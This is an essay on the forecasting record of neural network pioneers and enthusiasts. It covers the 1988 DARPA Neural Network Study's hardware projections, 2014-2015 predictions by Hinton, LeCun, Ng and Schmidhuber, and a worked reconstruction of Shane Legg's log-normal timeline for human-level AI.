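*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay about how far to trust the pioneers on the dangers of AI, argues that they don't deserve much credit for correctly predicting that neural networks would win. It says they chose the networks because these resembled the brain, whereas the networks probably work because they can represent each thing as a long list of numbers and so capture many kinds of similarity at once. The essay quotes Hinton as saying in 2023 that his father was a biologist, "so I was thinking in biological terms".

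A reader replied that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable, and asked whether its capabilities have nothing to do with rich representations of this kind. This is a good reply, because if brains achieve intelligence by adjusting connections between simple units, that is fair evidence that a machine could too, even for someone who doesn't know why it works. The essay's author answered that the pioneers still hadn't reasoned from first principles about how such networks improve with data and computing power, but admitted that this was a demanding standard.

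In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, Hinton (2006) noted that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same all over, and that after early damage a function can move to a different part of it. He inferred that the brain probably has one basic learning procedure for interpreting input from all the senses, which would be a strong reason to look for a general method instead of one for vision and another for speech.

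Bengio and LeCun called the brain "a working proof of the feasibility of AI", but denied that it can learn just anything. Their example was the optic nerve, with its millions of fibres. If every way of connecting them were equally likely, the genes could not specify the right one and a lifetime would be too short to learn it. A simple rule solves the problem: fibres that start next to each other end next to each other. Convolutional networks, a successful design suggested by biology, rely on a similar rule, since each unit takes input only from a patch of neighbouring pixels.

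The objection therefore applies more to the young Hinton than to Bengio and LeCun in 2007, whose argument about templates and depth didn't depend on the brain. But the brain was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. It shows that some network can do the job, but not that backpropagation is the way to train one, and Rumelhart and colleagues had explicitly doubted that brains learn that way. Nor could it indicate when neural networks would succeed, since brains were just as impressive in 1958, when Rosenblatt presented the perceptron.

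### Why a general method looks bad early

gwern also defends the sceptics in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, where he asks why he and nearly everyone else ignored neural networks, and whether they were wrong or just unlucky. He argues that the field was in a trap. When computers are slow and data is scarce, a researcher can always do better by building in knowledge by hand, and a general method looks worst because it has to learn everything. It therefore attracts little money and few people, which keeps it looking bad. Its supporters can say that it will win once computers are fast enough, but this sounds like wishful thinking, and they can't prove otherwise "until it's too late and everyone has retired". Somebody found the right techniques only when computing became so cheap that a poorly funded group could pay for many failed attempts.

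The digit results show how little a fair-minded sceptic had to go on. These are the lowest error rates that the networks' own supporters reported for each side:

| Source | Convolutional network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, mid-1990s | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1998 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Simard and colleagues, 2003 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The gap in 1998 was about ten of the 10,000 test digits. The support vector machine had nearly caught up in three years, with a version that also learned from distorted copies of the training digits. Even the plain version got only 1.1% wrong, though it had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. Someone extrapolating from 1998 might reasonably have bet on Vapnik's side. Even at ImageNet, where there was finally enough data, support vector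 machines won in 2010 and 2011.

gwern's argument does go too far in one respect. He asks which graph he should have believed, and says he can't remember any. The Bell Labs group had such graphs. They measured how error changed as the number of training examples grew, concluded that their network was too small, built a bigger one and got better results. That was a modest version of the reasoning that later drove the whole field. But the graphs were about digits, and it took a considerable leap to extend them to photographs, let alone to language.

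Supporters of almost any failing method can say that it only needs more computing power, and in 2000 an outsider had no easy way to tell which of them were right. It was reasonable to doubt that neural networks would win, but much less reasonable to mark a paper down for mentioning them, since publishing a few more such papers would have done little harm and the possible gain was large.

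## The neural network boom of the late 1980s and its missed dates

The pioneers seldom attached dates to their claims, but other supporters of neural networks did, and most of those dates have passed. Extravagant claims go back to Rosenblatt's perceptron, a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. The New York Times covered it in July 1958 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports that Rosenblatt claimed people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be "conscious of their existence". The claim is far-fetched, but it has not been proved wrong because it has no date.

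One claim from those years does have a date, but it is largely a misquotation. In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote that in 1962 a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted that computer programming would end by 1963 and that people would instead talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he identified the professor as Bernard Widrow and went back to the paper he thought he had been describing. Widrow had connected a computer to a small network with 102 adjustable weights and planned to have about 1,500 within a year. He also wrote that people would teach a future machine "with the language of men, not with machine language". Brooks had taken this to mean English and had applied it to the machine planned for the following year. Brooks, who had accused Widrow of overstatement, now admits that he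 overstated Widrow's claim.

Any second-hand forecast deserves suspicion, because a bolder claim makes a better story for both enthusiasts and critics.

### The DARPA study

By 1987 neural networks were fashionable again. About 2,000 people attended a conference on them in San Diego that summer. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked for ideas, it received almost 300 papers. Jasper Lupo, a DARPA official, commissioned a national study, partly because people disagreed about whether this was a new era in computing or a repeat of old promises. Widrow directed the work from October 1987 to February 1988, and the results appeared in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

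The participants met almost daily for five months and heard about 250 presentations. Rumelhart and Hopfield helped plan the research programme. Williams served on the theory panel, as did Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who later shared a Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error. Sejnowski and Jackel gave talks, as did Minsky, whose talk was titled "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman, who died before the study ended, asked what neural networks were good for, how anybody knew that, and what other methods could do the same job. Members of the group kept repeating his questions.

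Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber are not on the lists of panel members and speakers, so the study's forecasts can't be counted against them. The study concentrated on work in the United States, and Hinton was in Toronto. But the lists do include Rumelhart and Williams, who had written the 1986 backpropagation paper with Hinton, and Sejnowski, who had devised the Boltzmann machine with him. They also include Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, so the people who missed the dates overlapped with those who won the prizes.

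The panels also included people with a commercial interest in neural networks. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a company that made neural network hardware, served on the simulation panel, and Charles Elbaum of Nestor, a neural network software firm, served on the applications panel.

Even so, the panels reported that only four of the 77 applications they reviewed were in use outside the laboratory. Nestor's system assessed the risk of loans. The telephone company GTE was installing a network to monitor a production line for fluorescent lights. Intel sold a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words. The most successful of the four was a single artificial neuron, which steadied the signal in nearly all long-distance telephone systems. None of the four used special neural network hardware.

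The laboratory demonstrations were promising but small. Sejnowski's network, for instance, learned to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock on the sea floor. After training on 104 examples, it classified 90% of another 104 correctly, about as well as human operators. Widrow complained in his overview that hype cast "a dark shadow" over serious work of this kind.

### A hundred-thousandfold in six years

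Widrow's team measured hardware by storage, the number of interconnects (weighted connections between units) a machine could hold, and by speed, the number it could process each second. Processing an interconnect means multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total.

On this scale, a human brain, with about 10¹⁴ connections that each work about 100 times a second, reaches 10¹⁶ interconnects per second. A fly reaches about 10⁹. The computers on which researchers simulated neural networks typically managed about 10⁷, a hundredth of the fly's rate, and an IBM desktop computer managed 25,000.

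The team then projected that new technology would reach about 10¹⁰ interconnects, and about 10¹² interconnects per second, "over the next five or six years". That meant 1993 or 1994. Going from 10⁷ to 10¹² is a factor of 100,000, and

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 doublings.

Fitting 16.6 doublings into 72 months requires one every 4.3 months. At one doubling every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for computer chips, reaching the target would take 25 years, until about 2013. At the rate Simard and colleagues later estimated, 32-fold in eight years, it would take until about 2015.

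The speeds of actual machines fit the slower estimates. Each interconnect takes two arithmetic operations, so a computer's interconnects per second are at best half its operations per second. The fastest computer of late 1994, the Numerical Wind Tunnel in Japan, performed about 170 billion operations a second on a standard test, or at most 8.5 × 10¹⁰ interconnects per second, less than a tenth of the target. In 1997 the American supercomputer ASCI Red, which cost tens of millions of dollars, performed just over a trillion operations a second, about half of what was needed. In 2012 Hinton's students trained their ImageNet network on two graphics cards made for video games. Each card had a top speed of about 1.6 trillion operations a second, so the pair could process up to about 1.6 × 10¹² interconnects per second. A graduate student's computer therefore had the speed promised for 1994 about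 eighteen years later, although the cards' memory could hold only about 1.5 billion weights, 15% of the promised storage.

The comparison so far is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the figure of 10⁷ is for general-purpose machines that could simulate any network, while the target of 10¹² was for special chips and optical devices. Some special chips were already very fast in 1988, but they could hold hardly any connections. The last two columns of this table show how quickly each of three machines that MIT Lincoln Laboratory listed would have had to double its storage and its speed to meet both targets in six years.

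| Machine in 1988 | Interconnects held | Interconnects per second | Storage must double every | Speed must double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million | 9.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million | 5.9 months | 5.0 months |
| Bell Labs programmable chip | 4,400 | 44 billion | 3.4 months | 16 months |

For the Bell Labs chip, the speed target looks reasonable, since 16 months is close to the usual rate, but storage would have had to grow two-million-fold. Whichever machine one starts from, speed, storage or both would have had to grow faster than the chip industry has ever sustained.

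The study's simulation panel used a worked example to show how limited storage can reduce a chip's speed. A proposed chip had 1,024 multipliers, each running at 10 million steps a second, so it could process about 10 billion interconnects per second. But it could store only about 20,000. For a larger network, it would have to fetch weights from outside memory, and loading 1,024 weights took 2.56 microseconds, 25 times as long as using them. This would reduce its speed to 400 million interconnects per second.

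The hardware panel thought that designers might stack a thousand or more chips, which would bring storage to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ interconnects. To reach 10¹⁰, they would need optics, with the weights stored as holograms in a crystal. The panel was cautious about this, calling 10¹⁰ "not out of the question" and elsewhere describing optical devices and materials as poorly developed. In the overview, which is the part most readers see, the same possibility became something that "will" happen within five or six years.

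The simulation panel, by contrast, expected ordinary processors and memory chips to improve by "another order of magnitude" by 2000, or tenfold in twelve years. This was much too low, since the rate that Simard and colleagues estimated gives an improvement of about 180 times over twelve years. The publication's introduction praised the panels for their "consistency and agreement", although one forecast in the publication was far too fast and another was far too slow.

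The slow forecast led to a prediction that came true. The simulation panel estimated that recognising targets in infrared images in real time would take between 5 billion and 3 trillion interconnects per second, and concluded that ordinary technology would not reach that speed before 2000. Neural networks remained poor at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until 2012. But hardware can't have been the whole reason, because by 1997 ASCI Red was fast enough for all but the most demanding of the panel's cases. Vision also lacked data, as the pioneers came to recognise. The panel had noted that backpropagation needed very large training sets, and its request that DARPA supply large shared collections of sensor data has held up better than any of the study's hardware figures.

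### Whether money explains the miss

Perhaps the hardware was late because DARPA didn't pay for it. Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* (1988) that the study had suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. That November the agency announced $33 million over 17 months, after which it would review the results before deciding whether to spend more (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). That is about $23 million a year, a little less than half the recommended $50 million.

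Widrow's team also hedged its forecasts with conditions. It expected no major hardware bottlenecks "if a balanced technology development program is pursued", and warned that unless researchers got better tools, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Conditions like these make a forecast hard to prove wrong, since forecasters can always blame a disappointment on funders. But the team attached no condition to its promise of 10¹² interconnects per second.

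Lack of funding seems to explain little of the miss. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a friendly history whose first author had served on the hardware panel, reports that DARPA extended the programme to eight years, the length the study had recommended. It gives no total for the spending, which may still have fallen well short of $400 million. But the programme produced analogue and digital neural network chips, and Intel and others brought some to market before ordinary digital chips overtook them.

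Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University told Popular Science that building a chip for just one network could take two or three years. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they become 2.5 to 4 times faster in that time, and they can run any network. Dan Hammerstrom, who had founded a company that made one of the special chips, asked in a note printed with Alspector and Dietterich's history why anyone would design a new architecture when simply moving to the next manufacturing process doubles performance for the price. A bigger budget would have produced more special chips, but it is unlikely to have cut the doubling time from 18 months to four.

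Neural networks did eventually come to rely on special hardware. Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, which is what the study called for, and by 2020 Google, Intel and around 40 new companies were developing neural network chips. But the video game market paid for the graphics cards, and nobody in the study seems to have considered that possibility.

The warning about the wilderness also deserves less credit than it seems to. The simulation panel said that large-scale applications needed about a hundred times the speed and storage of 1988 simulators. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take ten years, so by the panel's standard ordinary computers should have been good enough by about 1998. Neural networks were out of favour by then, and they stayed that way for more than a decade while computers kept improving.

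### Other dates and how they turned out

The best-known forecast of the boom was DARPA's projection, reported by Popular Science in February 1989, that in five years the electronic neurons of a network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, explained why this would be useful. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," he said, because they can evade, choose routes and choose targets.

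Fields had moved from a claim about the number of connections to a very different claim about behaviour. By the study's measure, the fastest computer of 1994 could do the arithmetic of 85 flies, but nobody could make it behave like one. A machine needs the right weights as well as the capacity to use them, and somebody has to find a way of learning them. Many hardware forecasts sound more exciting than they are because they treat speed as if it were ability.

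Popular Science reprinted the article for its 150th anniversary. In an introduction, the magazine praised the author, Naomi Freundlich, as among the first journalists to anticipate the revival of AI, and credited her with one of the fullest insights into "what was about to unfold" over the next two decades. Freundlich reported clearly on backpropagation and on NETtalk, Sejnowski's network that learned to pronounce English. But the article's one dated forecast about the technology failed, and the introduction doesn't mention it. The article's reputation has improved in hindsight, as a scientist's can.

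Businesses had their own forecasts. In the early 1990s a Californian firm, Market Intelligence Research Corp, predicted that sales of neural networks would grow by 46% a year until 1998, and Tech Monitor reported the details. The firm put neural networks together with fuzzy logic, a way of programming with degrees of truth that was popular in Japanese washing machines. Combined sales would rise from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 1998. The two markets were roughly equal in 1991, so each was worth about $150 million. The firm expected fuzzy logic to grow by 76% a year, which gives

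neural networks: $150 million × 1.46⁷ ≈ $2.1 billion

fuzzy logic: $150 million × 1.76⁷ ≈ $7.8 billion

These add up to the predicted total. But the same firm predicted that neural networks would retake first place from fuzzy logic after the middle of the decade, while its own growth rates gave them about a quarter of fuzzy logic's sales. The forecast contradicts itself, so it could not have come true in full. Without sales figures for 1998, it is impossible to say how far off the 46% was.

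In *A Survey of Neural Networks*, Lawrence (1990) noted that unnamed forecasters expected neural networks to be a common household item by 2000, and asked how much of this was hype. In the mid-1990s Hugo de Garis, a researcher working in Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, but he had not built one by then.

Some people in the field were more cautious. Carver Mead of Caltech, who designed chips modelled on the eye and the ear, had as much reason as anyone to promise a takeover. But he told Wired in a 1994 interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that "we’re not going to take over the entire world in five years". He said that anyone fighting an entrenched technology has to pick a task where the new one has a slight edge. Estimates of when a thinking machine would arrive were also fairly restrained. In November 1988, The Christian Science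 Monitor's *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain* gave the range among researchers as 20 to 50 years, or never. That range runs from 2008 to 2038, so only the earliest predictions have clearly failed.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, overview: 10¹⁰ interconnects at 10¹² per second | 1994 | Missed |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulation panel: ordinary hardware improves tenfold | 2000 | Much too low |
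| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulation panel: vision stays out of reach of ordinary hardware | 2000 | Right about vision, doubtful about the reason |
| DARPA in Popular Science: networks approach a bee's complexity | 1994 | Missed |
| Market firm in Tech Monitor: sales grow 46% a year | 1998 | Unknown |
| Unnamed forecasters in Lawrence: a common household item | 2000 | Missed |
| Mead: no takeover within five years | 1999 | Right |
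| De Garis: a brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | Missed |

The two forecasts that came true were both predictions that something would not happen. The forecasts collected here are a small and skewed sample, since journalists prefer to quote bold claims and readers remember the silliest ones, so they can't establish what share of all neural network researchers got the timing wrong. They are still evidence that people who believed in the approach that eventually won, and who knew its technical details well, could be wrong by a decade or two.

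### What the boom delivered

The 1980s enthusiasts were right that neural networks would be useful in business. According to Popular Science, by early 1989 there were networks that checked signatures, read handwritten numbers on cheques, screened mortgage applications and identified abnormal heart rhythms. Some of these uses became widespread, above all cheque reading, where LeCun's system later handled a substantial share of American cheques.

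Lending was a popular early use because banks had thousands of past decisions for the networks to learn from. Nestor trained its mortgage system on 10,000 applications. The system agreed with the human underwriter on between 87% and 97% of the applications it decided, depending on how cautiously the user set it. Nestor reported that when they disagreed, the system better predicted which borrowers would pay. A small company in Massachusetts trained a similar network on 5,000 consumer loans, and its president told The Christian Science Monitor that it made mistakes "much less often than people do". Some caution is sensible because both companies were describing products they sold, but the task suited the method.

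Hecht-Nielsen had the greatest commercial success. He founded HNC in 1986, and the company came to specialise in detecting credit card fraud. The credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac bought it for $810 million in 2002, according to Mind Matters' *The Man Behind the First Billion-Dollar AI Business*, a recollection by a colleague who had also been an expert witness for HNC. (The price reaches a billion only after adjusting for inflation.) The market forecast implied that neural network sales would be about $2.1 billion in 1998 alone. That figure looks generous beside HNC's sale price, although the price of one company in 2002 can't establish the size of the whole market four years earlier.

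The same colleague describes how HNC's software estimated the distance between two purchases. American postcodes rise roughly from east to west, from 10001 in New York to 60007 in Chicago and 90001 in Los Angeles, so the programmers subtracted one code from the other. The software raised a warning when two purchases were close together in time but far apart in postcode. The best-known business success of the boom therefore relied partly on a hand-designed feature of the kind LeCun and Bengio hoped to do without.

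The successful products also needed little computing power. MIT Lincoln Laboratory put the mortgage system at 14,000 interconnects per second, Intel's speech recogniser at 12,000 and the monitor for the lighting factory at under 1,000. An ordinary desktop computer of 1988 could run any of them. The enthusiasts were right about applications that were already feasible, but wrong about the dates for those that needed thousands or millions of times more power. It is fairly safe to predict that a working system can be extended to a similar task, but much harder to predict when a machine will be able to see, because nobody knows beforehand everything that seeing requires.

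Sceptics saw some of these problems at the time. Thomas Knight, a computer scientist at MIT, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody could open up a neural network used for loans and change one of its rules. He asked how anyone would update the network if the government stopped letting people deduct mortgage interest from their taxes. In an expert system, a program made of rules taken from human specialists, an engineer could find the relevant rule and edit it. This was a real weakness of neural networks that people still complain about, though it did not stop them from becoming the dominant approach.

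Brooks made a more sweeping judgment in 1988, writing that neural networks were the latest in a series of booms and that they "can’t be expected to solve the world’s problems". He added that people who had lived through the first wave in the 1960s were less impressed than the new converts. He expected the pattern of great excitement followed by modest but real successes to continue, a prediction that described the next twenty years better than anything in the DARPA study.

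Brooks's judgments held up less well over a longer period. He had listed automatic stenographers and translators among the expectations of 1949 that looked unwarranted in hindsight, but by 2025 he accepted that both existed. He had also said that expert systems were "here to stay", but they have mostly disappeared, at least under that name. He now cites Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

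The DARPA study fits this pattern closely. It greatly overestimated how far hardware would advance by 1994, yet it called it "highly unlikely" that neural networks would replace expert systems or conventional data processing, and predicted that they would "find a niche". They remained in a niche for about twenty years. Lupo disagreed in his foreword. He thought neural networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology", which was much closer to the truth, but he gave no date.

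## Dates the later winners gave before 2015

In his earliest known forecast, Hinton gave himself six months to make neural networks work. His doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had taken up neural networks but abandoned them at about the time Hinton arrived. He now preferred symbolic AI, which gives a computer explicit rules and facts, and kept telling Hinton to switch. Hinton told Galanos (2024) in an interview that he used to promise to switch if he couldn't make his approach work in six months. When the time ran out, he would ask for another six. He added that it was lucky he hadn't told Longuet-Higgins it would take 50 years.

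This recollection comes from half a century later, though it is unflattering, and Hinton may have promised more than he believed so that he could stay on his course. But he set a six-month deadline each time and missed every one. When he arrived, the department's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory for about 40 researchers. The two graphics cards that his students used for ImageNet in 2012 had about 100,000 times as much memory, so he could not have met those deadlines.

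Few dated forecasts by the pioneers seem to survive from the next three decades. They become easier to find around 2014, when deep learning was suddenly famous and people started asking its leaders what would come next.

### Forecasts made in 2014 and early 2015

Answering questions from the public on Reddit in November 2014, Hinton said he would be disappointed if, in five years, nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*. That set a deadline of November 2019. He gave no probability, but saying he would be disappointed suggests he did not think it unlikely.

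Whether Hinton was right depends on what counts as a story. Researchers already had programs that wrote short descriptions of video clips. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection from a similar session in March 2015, lists a 2014 system that turned video into text among recent successes. If a single sentence such as "a man is playing a guitar" were enough, Hinton would have been predicting something that had more or less already happened.

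Hinton must have meant more than that. By late 2019 the better systems could pick out several events in a YouTube video of a few minutes and write a sentence about each. They often repeated themselves or misidentified the action, and they were poor at working out how one event led to another. On the natural reading, Hinton's forecast failed, but what he predicted did happen about four years later. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model following the plot of a 44-minute silent film, and in December 2026 summarising a YouTube video is an ordinary use of AI.

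In September 2014, Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep learning project and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the unusually precise forecast that in five years half of search queries would use speech or images (VentureBeat, *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech*, 2014). He was almost certainly wrong. Google announced in 2016 that voice accounted for 20% of American queries in its mobile app and on Android devices, and typing was still the normal way to search in 2019. Recognising speech had become much easier, but Ng was also predicting people's habits, and someone on a train may prefer to type even if the phone understands every word.

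LeCun made his clearest dated forecast in February 2014, when he told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that many top universities would have data science departments in ten years. He was right if departments with slightly different names count. Yale and Carnegie Mellon renamed their statistics departments "Statistics and Data Science" in 2017, and in 2023 Berkeley opened a college with data science in its name. When he made the forecast, LeCun had just stepped down as founding director of New York University's data science centre, so he knew the subject firsthand.

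Three months later, someone asked Yann LeCun in his own Reddit session what the biggest applications of machine learning would be in the coming decade. He named language understanding and dialogue systems, self-driving cars, and robots for jobs such as maintenance, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. By 2024 hundreds of millions of people had talked to a chatbot. Driverless taxis carried paying passengers in a few American cities, a success but hardly one of the decade's biggest applications. Maintenance robots were still rare. LeCun's list reflected researchers' work reasonably well but was a poor guide to how soon each application would arrive.

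Schmidhuber's session took place two months after the end of 2014, close enough to show what he thought before language models became famous. He said that serious uses of recurrent networks in real robots, trained by trial and error, "might also happen within the next 5 years". In 2019 OpenAI used such a network to control a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, which was an impressive experiment but not a practical application. Schmidhuber said only that serious uses might happen, so his prediction can't really be called wrong.

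His hardware forecasts are more interesting because they don't fit together. Large recurrent networks had about a billion connections in 2015, he said, and would soon have a trillion at the same price. The human brain has perhaps a thousand trillion, and he thought that matching it economically might take "another decade of hardware development or so". He also expected computers to be more than 10,000 times faster in 2035 for the same money, assuming that Moore's law, the steady doubling of what a chip can do, continued. A gain of 10,000 times over 20 years means

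log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or one every 18 months.

Going from a billion connections to a thousand trillion is a millionfold gain, which takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years at the same rate. Perhaps Schmidhuber was allowing for the slowness of the brain's connections, or counting his decade from the point when a trillion connections became affordable, though even from there the remaining thousandfold gain would take 15 years. By 2025 nobody had built an affordable network on the scale of the brain. He overestimated by much less than the DARPA study, which promised a hundred-thousandfold gain in six years, but he too expected more from hardware than his own growth rate allowed.

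### Refusing to date human-level AI

The same people were far more cautious about machines as intelligent as humans. LeCun told Piatetsky that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", but would not say how much. He compared a researcher with a new method to a driver who thinks he is on an open highway but is really in thick fog, in a car park with a brick wall at the end. He said this had happened with perceptrons, rule-based systems, neural networks and support vector machines, and might happen with deep learning.

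He also had a more technical reason for doubting Kurzweil's "singularity", a point at which progress becomes explosively fast. Early on, exponential growth looks much like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens. A simple sigmoid is

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When t is well below zero, the sigmoid f(t) is almost exactly the exponential eᵗ. At t = −4 the two differ by less than 2%, but at t = 2 the exponential is 7.4 and the sigmoid is 0.88. Someone with only early data can't tell which curve it comes from. This is a good argument against being confident in a date, and an equally good one against being confident that progress will soon stop.

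In his Reddit session LeCun was a little more definite, saying that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence were still "very, very far" away. He gave no number, but his words suggest he expected them to take longer than ten years. Ng went further. Shakirov's 2016 survey, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying in early 2015 that there might be a chance of evil killer robots "in hundreds of years". This is a forecast about evil robots, and a machine could be as clever as a person without being evil. But a reader's comment on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) described Ng as thinking both that human-level AI was ridiculously far away and that forecasts beyond five years were useless. If that summary is fair, Ng broke his own rule, since the first view is itself a forecast well beyond five years.

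In 2007, Schmidhuber wrote of an Omega point in 2040. Asked in 2015 about the next 5, 10 and 20 years, he skipped the ten-year question as too difficult, described the computers of 2035, and then admitted he had "no idea what is going to happen". He compared a person predicting humanity's future to a single neuron predicting what its brain will do.

Hinton also showed caution by avoiding specific long-range predictions. Times Higher Education reported that when he launched a neuroscience institute in London in the late 1990s, he called artificial intelligence "hopelessly primitive" compared with human beings at general-purpose tasks, a remark about the present with no forecast. In the 2014 session he said he had just come to believe that deep learning would do real reasoning "in the not too distant future". A DeepMind network that had learned to sort lists changed his mind. By 2016, in a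 remark that Shakirov quotes, he was refusing to predict anything more than five years ahead. He had used the same five-year horizon for video, and he used it again that year for radiology.

Before 2015, Bengio and Sutskever seem to have given no date for human-level AI. Bengio later said in Microsoft's *A conversation with AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* that people often asked him how close that was, and that he always answered "I don't know", because no serious scientist should give a straight answer.

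These refusals were honest, and they compare well with the confident dates of the 1980s. But the researchers who refused to give dates can't be credited with foreseeing when powerful AI would arrive. They could have given a range of dates with probabilities instead of a single year or no date at all. Bengio's rule would have discouraged this, though someone who gives a wide range isn't claiming to know the answer.

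### Legg's distribution

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a blog post from the last days of the year, Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still put the mode, the single most likely year, at about 2025. His expected value, the probability-weighted average, was 2028, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

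His argument began with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. If the trend continued, he thought, computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle, and the problem would be to find the right algorithms. For this he relied on neuroscience, where researchers were quickly working out how the brain learns from reward. Their findings looked to him like a sensible design for an intelligent machine. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do its job.

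In a post on 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative, and it has a long tail of late dates, which is why the mean comes after the mode. If μ is the centre of the bell curve and σ its width, then

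mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2).

Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean 17. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

17/14 = exp(3σ²/2), so σ² ≈ 0.129 and σ ≈ 0.36.

The median is then 14 × exp(0.129) ≈ 15.9 years, which falls near the end of 2027. Leaving 5% of the probability on each side gives

15.9 × exp(±1.645 × 0.36) ≈ 8.8 and 28.8 years,

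or a 90% range from about 2020 to 2040. The whole curve follows from the two numbers Legg gave:

| By the end of | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI | 6% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 87% | 95% |

This range is somewhat later than the 2018 to 2036 range Legg gave two years earlier, although he said he had changed nothing. Part of the difference may come from how the range is defined. Because the curve is skewed, the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability begins and ends earlier than the range that leaves out 5% at each end. For the 2011 curve, the shortest range runs from about 2019 to 2038, which is closer to what he wrote in 2009.

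A much larger discrepancy has no such explanation. Earlier in 2011, in reply to a list of questions about the risks of AI, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. That left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never, but his log-normal curve from the same year puts that chance below 1%. The middle of his forecast was steady, but he was much less sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2050 than the curve implies.

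Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, objected to the 2009 post because other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates. He argued that anyone who put 90% on an 18-year window needed a good explanation of why the others were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and trends in computing, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample. Shulman named Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist who worked on both minds and machines and strongly disagreed with Legg. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and then dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as shaky.

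Shulman made the stronger argument. Even if 2028 turns out to be an excellent guess, a forecaster who knows that other experts disagree should usually spread the probability more widely. Legg's central date was also 16 to 19 years ahead, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found a third of all expert dates. But unlike most such forecasters, he kept the same date as the years went by.

### Legg's nearer dates

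In the 2009 post, Legg also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The record in November 2020 was 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and a machine in Tennessee passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022. His estimate was too high by a factor of a little over two, or about two years too early, which is a good result for a ten-year forecast.

Legg was less accurate about home computers. In a talk on Halloween 2009, he assumed that desktop machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s. Wood (2009), who wrote up the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought this was its least contentious part. In late 2022, the best graphics card for home users performed about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at the precision Legg normally quoted, a twelfth of what he expected. At the much lower precision that neural networks can tolerate,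 the same card reached about two-thirds of his figure.

In the same talk he correctly predicted that in the early 2020s there would still be no practical theory of how to make a highly intelligent machine safe. This was the most pessimistic claim he made in the talk.

At the end of 2011 Legg made a more ambitious forecast, that he would see an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. It would have learned nearly all of this for itself, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. For some time, the nearest thing to such a system was Gato, a network that his company, DeepMind, announced in May 2022.

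| What Legg required | Separate systems at the end of 2019 | Gato in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Yes | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Yes | No |
| Basic movement control | Yes | Yes |
| Basic language | Yes | Yes, though poor |
| Abilities mostly learned | Yes | Yes |
| Simple problems, including new ones | Partly | Partly |
| Everything in one system | No | No |

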